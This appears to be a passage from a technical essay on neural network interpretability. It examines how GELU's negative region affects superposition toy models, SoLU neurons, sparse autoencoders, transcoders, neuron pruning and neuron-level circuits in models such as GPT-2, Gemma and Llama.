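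But a variation of 1.3 usually does less harm than a neuron firing, because a neuron writes in a single direction while the variation is spread over all 768 dimensions of the residual stream. If the output weight vectors have length 1 and random directions, a later neuron that reads along one direction receives noise of about 1.3/√768 ≈ 0.05. In a real layer, the same active features interfere with many neurons at once, so the errors are unlikely to be fully independent and could either cancel or add up along a direction that later neurons read.

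### Can GELU neurons learn to act like ReLU neurons?

Training can keep inactive neurons out of the dip by making their biases negative enough. It can also make the input weights larger. Tripling the weights and bias in the first example gives N(−3, 0.81). If the output weights are then cut to a third, the layer's variation falls from 1.3 to about 0.6, while the signal from a strongly active neuron stays about the same.

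The best evidence for this reply is that the universal neurons Gurnee and colleagues identified have large negative biases and large weights, as we would expect if the reply were right. But they report these as percentiles within a layer, so we don't know whether a typical universal neuron's pre-activation is near −1, where the leak is still substantial, or near −3.

The evidence is weaker for all the other neurons, which make up at least 95% of each model. Most have nearly Gaussian pre-activations, which could be centred inside or outside the dip. At least some neurons don't avoid the dip, such as neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small, which seems to be in it on most tokens. Ordinary training also doesn't seem to make GPT-2 as ReLU-like as it could be, since Szatkowski and colleagues needed an extra penalty to push it that far.

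Training can even push biases the other way. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU hidden layer to their storage model, training made the hidden biases positive, so the neurons stayed on and behaved linearly. They considered this a weakness of the toy model, because ReLU did not help with the task. But some neurons in the early layers of GPT-2 are also on for nearly every token, so a theory that treats every neuron as a rarely active detector would misdescribe them.

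### Negative values and more than one off state

Antipodal pairs depend heavily on the assumption that feature values are never negative. If feature A has direction +1 and feature B has direction −1, then h = −0.8 must mean that B is 0.8. If A could also be −0.8, it would produce the same h, and no activation function could tell the two cases apart. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* explicitly makes the same assumption, noting that ReLU corrects errors because the true values are nonnegative.

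Negative GELU outputs don't directly contradict this assumption, because a neuron's activation is not the value of a feature and may be negative simply because the feature is absent. Neurons such as the one in Pythia that separates function words below zero are clearer exceptions. A gated neuron can have large positive and negative activations, but that could fit the toy model well. If each sign represents its own feature, as Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest, the neuron stores an antipodal pair.

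The assumption of a single off state fails more plainly. In the AND example, GELU outputs −0.16 when both features are absent and 0 when one is present, although both cases should count as "off". A later layer that sums many such outputs gets a total that depends on how many of the neurons have one active input. A bias can't correct this, because that number changes from token to token. Adler and Shavit's exact construction needs ReLU's single off state, but a trained network may not, since later layers can adapt to the difference or even use it.

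### Features that occur together

The basic toy model draws each feature independently, but in real text, "medical article" and "name of a drug" occur together far more often than they would by chance. Neuron activations, such as those of neurons 2 and 2123 in GPT-2 Small, aren't always independent either.

Superposition doesn't require features to be independent, but their arrangement depends on whether they are. Elhage and colleagues found that their models tended to give correlated features perpendicular directions. If there was no room for that, the models placed the features close together, and if there was still too little room, they merged the features into one. Features that never occurred together tended to get directions that interfered negatively. Olah and colleagues tested a model with two sets of 100 features, in which only one set could be active at a time. Interference between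 the sets varied more than interference within them and was sometimes strongly negative.

GELU would change how much these arrangements add to the loss. ReLU removes all negative interference, while GELU lets through the most in its dip and almost none at much more negative inputs. A GELU network might therefore learn arrangements with strong negative interference rather than mild. Training ReLU and GELU toy models on the same correlated features could test this prediction.

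### Very large values

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limit of 1 on feature values is arbitrary, and they mention exponential and power-law distributions as natural alternatives. Real activations can be far larger than 1, but the size of the underlying features is harder to determine because rescaling a feature's direction changes its value.

The negative biases in the toy model can cancel interference only because it has an upper limit. In the pentagon, a feature with the value 1 adds 0.31 to each of its neighbours, and a bias of −0.31 cancels it. A feature with the value 10 adds 3.1, which leaves 2.8 after the bias. GELU and ReLU give nearly the same output for an input of 2.8.

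Antipodal pairs don't have this problem, because ReLU removes negative interference of any size. GELU does even better when the interference is very large, because the interference pushes the pre-activation past the dip. With heavy-tailed features, antipodal pairs might therefore work better than pentagons, at least under a squared loss, which penalizes rare large errors heavily. The basic result that sparse features can share dimensions would still hold.

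### The SoLU experiment

If the activation function affects how a network arranges its features, changing it might make the neurons easier to understand. Elhage and colleagues tested this in *Softmax Linear Units* by training language models with a new function, SoLU, which multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

In SoLU, large pre-activations suppress small ones. Pre-activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 give about 2, 0, 2 and 0, while four pre-activations of 1 give 0.25 each. Spreading a feature over many neurons therefore weakens it, while concentrating it in a single neuron preserves its strength.

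SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. A normalization step after SoLU removed this loss in performance. Elhage and colleagues then compared the neurons of these models with those of ordinary transformers at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. They judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages on which it fired strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

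In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. With 240 neurons of each type, a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, which could be chance with just 60 neurons of each type. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU fell about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so SoLU doesn't explain the whole increase.

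The experiment shows that changing the architecture can affect how many neurons look interpretable when they fire strongly, with little or no loss in performance. It doesn't show that the neurons have fewer meanings overall, because the judges didn't look at weak activations. The normalization step can enlarge weak activations again, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that features spread over many neurons survive this way. They sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalization, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. This check was informal and not blinded. They later became more pessimistic about judging any neuron by its strongest activations.

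*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) applies a stricter test to single weights. An explanation passes only if it correctly identifies, on new text, where the weight matters and where it doesn't. In two models trained to have mostly zero weights, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights had explanations that passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M. A similar test of SoLU neurons would have to cover their weak activations too.

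The SoLU experiment also doesn't support the idea that exact zeros make neurons interpretable. Like GELU, SoLU gives a small negative output for every negative pre-activation and almost never an exact zero. It differs from GELU mainly in making neurons in the same layer compete, so we can't infer from the experiment whether removing GELU's negative region would make neurons more interpretable.

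## What changes for sparse autoencoders and transcoders?

The SoLU experiment changed the model to make its neurons easier to understand. A sparse autoencoder leaves the model as it is and describes a layer's activations with a larger set of directions, only a few of which should be needed at any token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied this method to the MLP layer of a small language model. That layer uses ReLU, whose outputs are never negative, so the study did not have to handle negative activations like those GELU produces.

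### The equations

Let a be the vector of a layer's activations at one token. The autoencoder computes a value for each latent and then rebuilds the vector from those values:

f = ReLU(E(a − b) + e)

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here E is the encoder matrix, e is the encoder bias and b is the decoder bias. Each latent has a direction dᵢ of length 1, whose entries are its decoder weights, one per neuron. Training minimizes the average over many tokens of

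|a − â|² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes the latents towards zero, and λ sets its strength.

This method doesn't require activations to be non-negative. People who doubt that it suits GELU layers may have that assumption in mind, or they may be assuming that the latents are never negative or that a few latents are enough. These three assumptions fail in different ways.

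### Negative activations

If we add the same vector s to every activation vector a and to b, then a − b stays the same, so every latent keeps its value. The reconstruction shifts by s, as the data did, so the error doesn't change. Adding 0.17 to every GELU output, as AdaLog does, would therefore make no difference to a sparse autoencoder, since the same latents describe the original layer and the shifted, all-positive layer equally well.

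The decoder bias only adds a constant to a neuron's reconstructed activation, but latents can also lower it because decoder weights can be negative. Suppose a neuron's activation is −0.05 on average and −0.16 at certain function words. A latent for those words can have a negative decoder weight for this neuron and lower its reconstructed activation by 0.11. The equations allow negative reconstructions even when the data come from a ReLU layer.

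### Two signs on one direction

The ReLU in the encoder prevents latents from being negative, which matters if the activations vary in both directions along one axis. Suppose the coefficient of a direction d is 0 on 98% of tokens, 1 on 1% and −1 on 1%. An autoencoder with nonnegative latents can give d and −d a latent each, or it can subtract d from the bias and let a single latent take the values 0, 1 and 2.

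| Representation | Latents needed | Share of tokens with an active latent | Average L1 penalty, divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for d and −d | 2 | 2% | 0.02 |
| One latent and a shifted bias | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| One latent that can be negative | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |

Shifting the bias saves a latent but makes the penalty 50 times larger, so training will favour two separate latents.

*AbsTopK* (2025) proposes fixing this by letting latents be negative. It builds on TopK autoencoders, which replace the L1 penalty by keeping only the k largest latents at each token. AbsTopK instead keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both ends of an axis, such as male and female. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also allows negative latents, but does so by modifying JumpReLU, which leaves a latent unchanged above a learned threshold and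 sets it to zero below. The modified version has a threshold on each side of zero.

A plain GELU neuron gains little from this because its large deviations from its average are all positive. If its average activation is −0.05, it can fall at most 0.12 below that average but can rise far above it. Gated neurons have large activations of both signs, so a dictionary of nonnegative latents should need two latents for each neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this pattern in a dictionary with 262,144 nonnegative latents for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Neurons with any closely matching latents had a median of two, typically one for each sign.

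Using one signed latent for such a neuron would save space, but the latent might be harder to interpret, because the neuron's positive and negative values respond to nearly perpendicular directions and can have unrelated meanings rather than opposite ones like male and female. A transcoder, which reads the layer's input, couldn't represent such a neuron with one signed latent, because the latent's positive and negative values would have to respond to exactly opposite directions.

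### Many small activations

The L1 penalty has a direct effect on small values. Suppose the activation vector is b + t · d, and a single latent with direction d has to represent it. Training then minimizes (t − f)² + λf, which gives f = t − λ/2 when t is above λ/2 and f = 0 otherwise. The penalty shrinks every active latent by λ/2 and discards anything smaller. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, designed their variant because of such side effects, and they report a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. (The name refers to a gate in the autoencoder, not to gated MLPs.)

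A few latents can't describe thousands of independent small variations, even with a better rule for choosing them. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons whose activations are independent Gaussians with equal variance. If each latent represents one neuron's deviation in one direction, above or below its mean, the best 64 latents at a token capture about 15% of the variance. A dictionary of 262,144 random directions would raise this to only about a quarter, by a rough calculation. If the neurons are instead plain GELU neurons with independent N(0, 1) pre-activations, the 64 strongest capture about 27%.

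The share of the total error this causes depends on how large the small activations are relative to the large ones. Suppose three neurons have activations of 3 and the rest vary with a standard deviation of 0.024, as inactive neurons do when their pre-activations follow N(−1, 0.09). Leaving out the small variations loses about 6% of the squared length of the combined vector. If their standard deviation were 0.1, it would lose 53%.

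Small activations are easier to reconstruct when they vary together. If one property of the text moves a thousand neurons by 0.05 each in a fixed pattern, their combined deviation has a length of 1.6, and a single latent can reproduce all of it. The error consists of the variation that has no such shared pattern, so the distributions of single neurons don't determine how well a dictionary will reconstruct the activations.

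The squared error also weights all directions in activation space equally, although many of them don't affect the model. The output weights of an MLP layer in GPT-2 Small turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions have no effect on the residual stream. An autoencoder trained on the activations still uses latents to represent these directions.

### Dictionaries for hidden activations

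Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and the run they examined most closely had 4,096. Replacing the layer's activations with that run's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 21% as much as setting all the activations to zero, so they say the dictionary recovers 79% of the loss. Another run, with 131,072 latents and a weak penalty, recovered 94.5%.

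The percentage depends on the baseline. Setting all activations to zero removes their means as well as their variation, but the autoencoder's bias can supply the means even when no latent is active. The autoencoder could therefore get credit for information that is the same at every token. A baseline that fixes each activation at its mean would avoid this for both ReLU and GELU.

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the latents reflect the trained model or only the text. They shuffled the entries of every weight matrix and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. They found that many of its latents responded to single tokens, but could not find sensible interpretations for the others. For the trained model, they asked the language model Claude to judge from a description of each latent or neuron which tokens it makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for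 latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Work on GELU models began at about the same time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) trained dictionaries on Pythia models, using activations from the residual stream, the MLP or the attention heads. According to a comment by Conmy, Rajamanoharan and colleagues experimented on GELU-1L, a one-layer GELU model. These studies show that people can train dictionaries on GELU models, but they don't show how much harder GELU makes the training.

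No one seems to have published a comparison of dictionaries for a ReLU layer and a GELU layer in otherwise identical models. Comparing the 79% from Bricken and colleagues with a score from Pythia would mix the effect of the activation function with the effects of differences in depth, width, training data and the autoencoder. A direct test would be to train two one-layer models that differ only in activation function, fit dictionaries to both in the same way, and report the error separately for large and small activations.

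Later projects often avoid hidden activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, trains its MLP autoencoders on the layer's output, after the output weights have combined the neurons. Small activations therefore matter only through their effect on this output, which can look Gaussian rather than sparse, as in Zhou and Bordelon's model.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the MLP layer's input r and predicts the layer's output y:

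f = ReLU(Er + e)

ŷ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

A transcoder never receives the neurons' activations, so it doesn't have to reproduce individual negative GELU outputs. It only has to reproduce the neurons' combined output. If many neurons have activations in GELU's negative dip at every token, the decoder bias b can supply their average contribution.

Transcoders may cope less well with gated layers. For Gemma 2 2B, *Gemma Scope* found that replacing MLP layers with transcoders raised the model's loss more than replacing their outputs with autoencoder reconstructions. The paper suggests that transcoders scale less well to larger models or newer architectures, such as those with gated MLPs. This is plausible because an active transcoder latent is a linear function of the input, while a strongly active gated neuron is roughly the product of two such functions. But the autoencoder also has an easier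 task, because it receives the MLP output it has to reconstruct.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

A simpler replacement for an MLP layer is the layer itself with most of its neurons switched off. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the 32, 64 or 128 activations with the largest absolute values in each layer and set the rest to zero. They judged the result in two ways:

- Reconstruction: the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error in the layer's output divided by that output's variance. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a constant prediction equal to the average.
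- Replacement: the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and the altered model, which is 0 when they are identical.

In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned layers did badly on both. Their fraction of unexplained variance was above 1, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

Shabalin and Piotrowski think the likely cause is a normalization step that Gemma 3 applies to the output of each MLP layer. A simplified calculation shows how this step could increase the error. Suppose the kept neurons supply a share s of the output's squared length and the dropped neurons supply a perpendicular remainder. The relative squared error is then 1 − s, which can't exceed 1. If normalization scales the pruned output back to the original length, the error becomes 2 − 2√s. For s = 0.2, the error rises from 0.8 to 1.11. Losing the dropped neurons' average contribution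 could also add to the error.

They then trained small corrections, using about 160 million tokens of web text. The training lowered the reconstruction error and the KL divergence together.

| Correction to the pruned output y | What it can restore |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Linear map: Wy + b | A constant, and anything that follows linearly from the kept neurons' output |
| Linear map and skip term: Wy + Vr + b | Also anything that is linear in the layer's input r |
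| Both, and an extra vector for each active neuron | Also effects specific to the neurons that are kept |

The linear map alone brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders, but its unexplained variance remained substantially higher. The additional terms reduced the unexplained variance further but not the KL divergence. The same pattern appeared in the other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. According to the appendix, the transcoders' unexplained variance in every model lies between that of the linear map alone and that of the version with the skip term. According to the main text, however, the extra terms close only some of the gap.

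Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. This suggests that the small activations account for much of the variation in a layer's output but less of its effect on the next-token prediction, when a constant and a linear correction compensate for removing them. The effect of the skip term also suggests that the discarded activations together behave partly like a linear function of the input.

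The comparison with transcoders isn't quite even, because the neurons' corrections were trained to match the model's predictions and the paper describes no such training for the transcoders. Applying the same linear map to the transcoders' output and training it on the same 160 million tokens would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from this training.

The average KL divergence can also be low even if pruning harms a specific ability, such as grammar, which Kong and colleagues found got worse when they clamped negative gate values. Running their grammar tests on the pruned models would show whether the discarded activations also matter for grammar.

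All the models in these experiments are gated, so the results don't apply directly to GPT-2 or BERT. Pruning a gated layer can keep large negative activations, but pruning a plain GELU layer would discard every negative activation whenever enough neurons had activations above 0.17. The average contribution of the discarded neurons could also be larger in a plain layer, because its inactive neurons all have negative activations. To separate these effects in GPT-2, one could correct the pruned layers first with a constant alone and then with the full linear map.

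### Latents that match single neurons

If a few strong neurons contribute so much of a layer's output, a transcoder might learn to copy them. To look for copies, Shabalin and Piotrowski split each gated neuron into a positive and a negative half and counted a latent as a match if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same half. Chance matches are not a concern because, with 2,560 dimensions, as in Gemma 3 4B, the closest of 20,480 random directions to a given direction would typically have a similarity below 0.1.

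Matching latents are a minority of the dictionary but are active far more often than the others. These are the shares two-thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models, with the cutoff at 0.6:

| Model | Share of latents that match a neuron | Share of all latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

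All four dictionaries have 262,144 latents, but the larger models have more neurons per layer to match, which partly explains the rise with model size.

The shares are lower when the cutoff is 0.7 and the average covers the whole second half of each model. In 13 public transcoders, matching latents then account for 14% to 59% of activations, and for more than half in seven. In Gemma 3 4B, the share is 22% in the first half of the model and 53% in the second.

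In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, matching latents mostly reproduce their neurons' highest activations and are inactive for weaker ones. They are typically active about a third as often as their neurons, even when a neuron counts as active only if it is among the 32 strongest.

This may make the latents easier to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model text examples for each of two neurons, or each of two latents, and asked it which of the two a new example belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with latents when all the examples came from the strongest activations, but clearly worse with neurons when the examples covered the whole range of activations. A neuron's strong activations can therefore have one recognizable meaning while its weaker ones mix several.

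To test whether the remaining latents are real parts of the model's computation, one can check whether they reappear when training starts from a different random seed. In a dictionary of about 256,000 latents trained with TopK, about 20,400 reappeared, and 12,600 of those matched a neuron. With JumpReLU, about 67,000 reappeared but only 13,000 latents matched a neuron, so at least four-fifths of the stable ones did not match one. Shabalin and Piotrowski's claim that most stable latents are copies of neurons therefore depends on the training method.

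Another test compares how the outputs of the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in the input. The cosine similarity between their matrices of derivatives was about 0.3 for the full transcoder. It was also about 0.3 with only the latents that match a neuron, but about 0.05 with only the rest. This supports the view that most latents without a matching neuron help reconstruct the layer's outputs without reproducing how the layer computes them.

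Latents can still represent something useful. For 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the latent and the neuron that best detected each pair in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The example that activated the latent most strongly contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, while the example that activated the neuron most strongly never did. But on 113 broader classification tasks, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best latent in all eight models they tested.

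A missing match is also only weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second MLP with the same architecture and width to imitate one Gemma layer, only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in the copy.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Counting the units in a circuit tests sparsity differently from measuring reconstruction error, because the count can leave out activations that don't affect the task.

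*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) compares neurons with transcoder latents in GPT-2 Small, a plain GELU model, on the task of completing a phrase like "from 1737 to 17" with a later year. It ranks the neurons and latents of one late MLP layer by variance, keeps the top k (from 1 to 100), and sets the others to zero. A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to reach the same level.

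Setting the other neurons to zero also removes their average contribution, whereas a transcoder's decoder bias still supplies it. Part of the latents' advantage could therefore come from that constant bias.

Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the excluded neurons at their average activations. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance whether "are" or "is" should follow "The parents". They scored each circuit by

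faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb, and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If m is 4 for the model, 0 for nothing and 3.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95.

They chose the units on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 others. About 200 neurons, out of 458,752 at each position in the sentence, gave near-perfect faithfulness. This count treats the same neuron at two positions as two neurons. Sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs needed about as many latents.

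Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as "neurons". Using the activations before the output weights instead made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. Estimating each neuron's effect with RelP rather than the usual method removed most of the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoders. RelP treats parts of the nonlinearities as constants.

RelP would need care in GPT-2 because its slope estimates could have the wrong sign. For SiLU, it holds the logistic factor constant when computing the slope. The equivalent rule for GELU would hold Φ(x) constant, which omits the term x · φ(x) that creates the dip. At a pre-activation of −1.5, the estimated slope would be 0.07, while the true slope is −0.13. Arora and colleagues always test the finished circuit on the original model, so such an error could lead to a poor choice of neurons but not to a falsely high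 score.

They also traced how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An automatic search found 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and grouped them by ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They list 13 of the 23 by their negative activations, which in a gated neuron can be as strong as positive ones. Weakening or amplifying a group usually changed the answer as expected. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron's activation made the model name the state instead of its capital.

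Newer work extends the approach to larger models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where short descriptions can predict a neuron's strong activations.

The GPT-2 and Llama experiments differ in the task, how they choose neurons and how they treat the rest, as well as in the type of MLP, so we can't tell whether plain GELU neurons form larger circuits than gated ones. Repeating the year experiment in GPT-2 Small with the excluded neurons set to their average activations would be an easy way to remove one of these differences.
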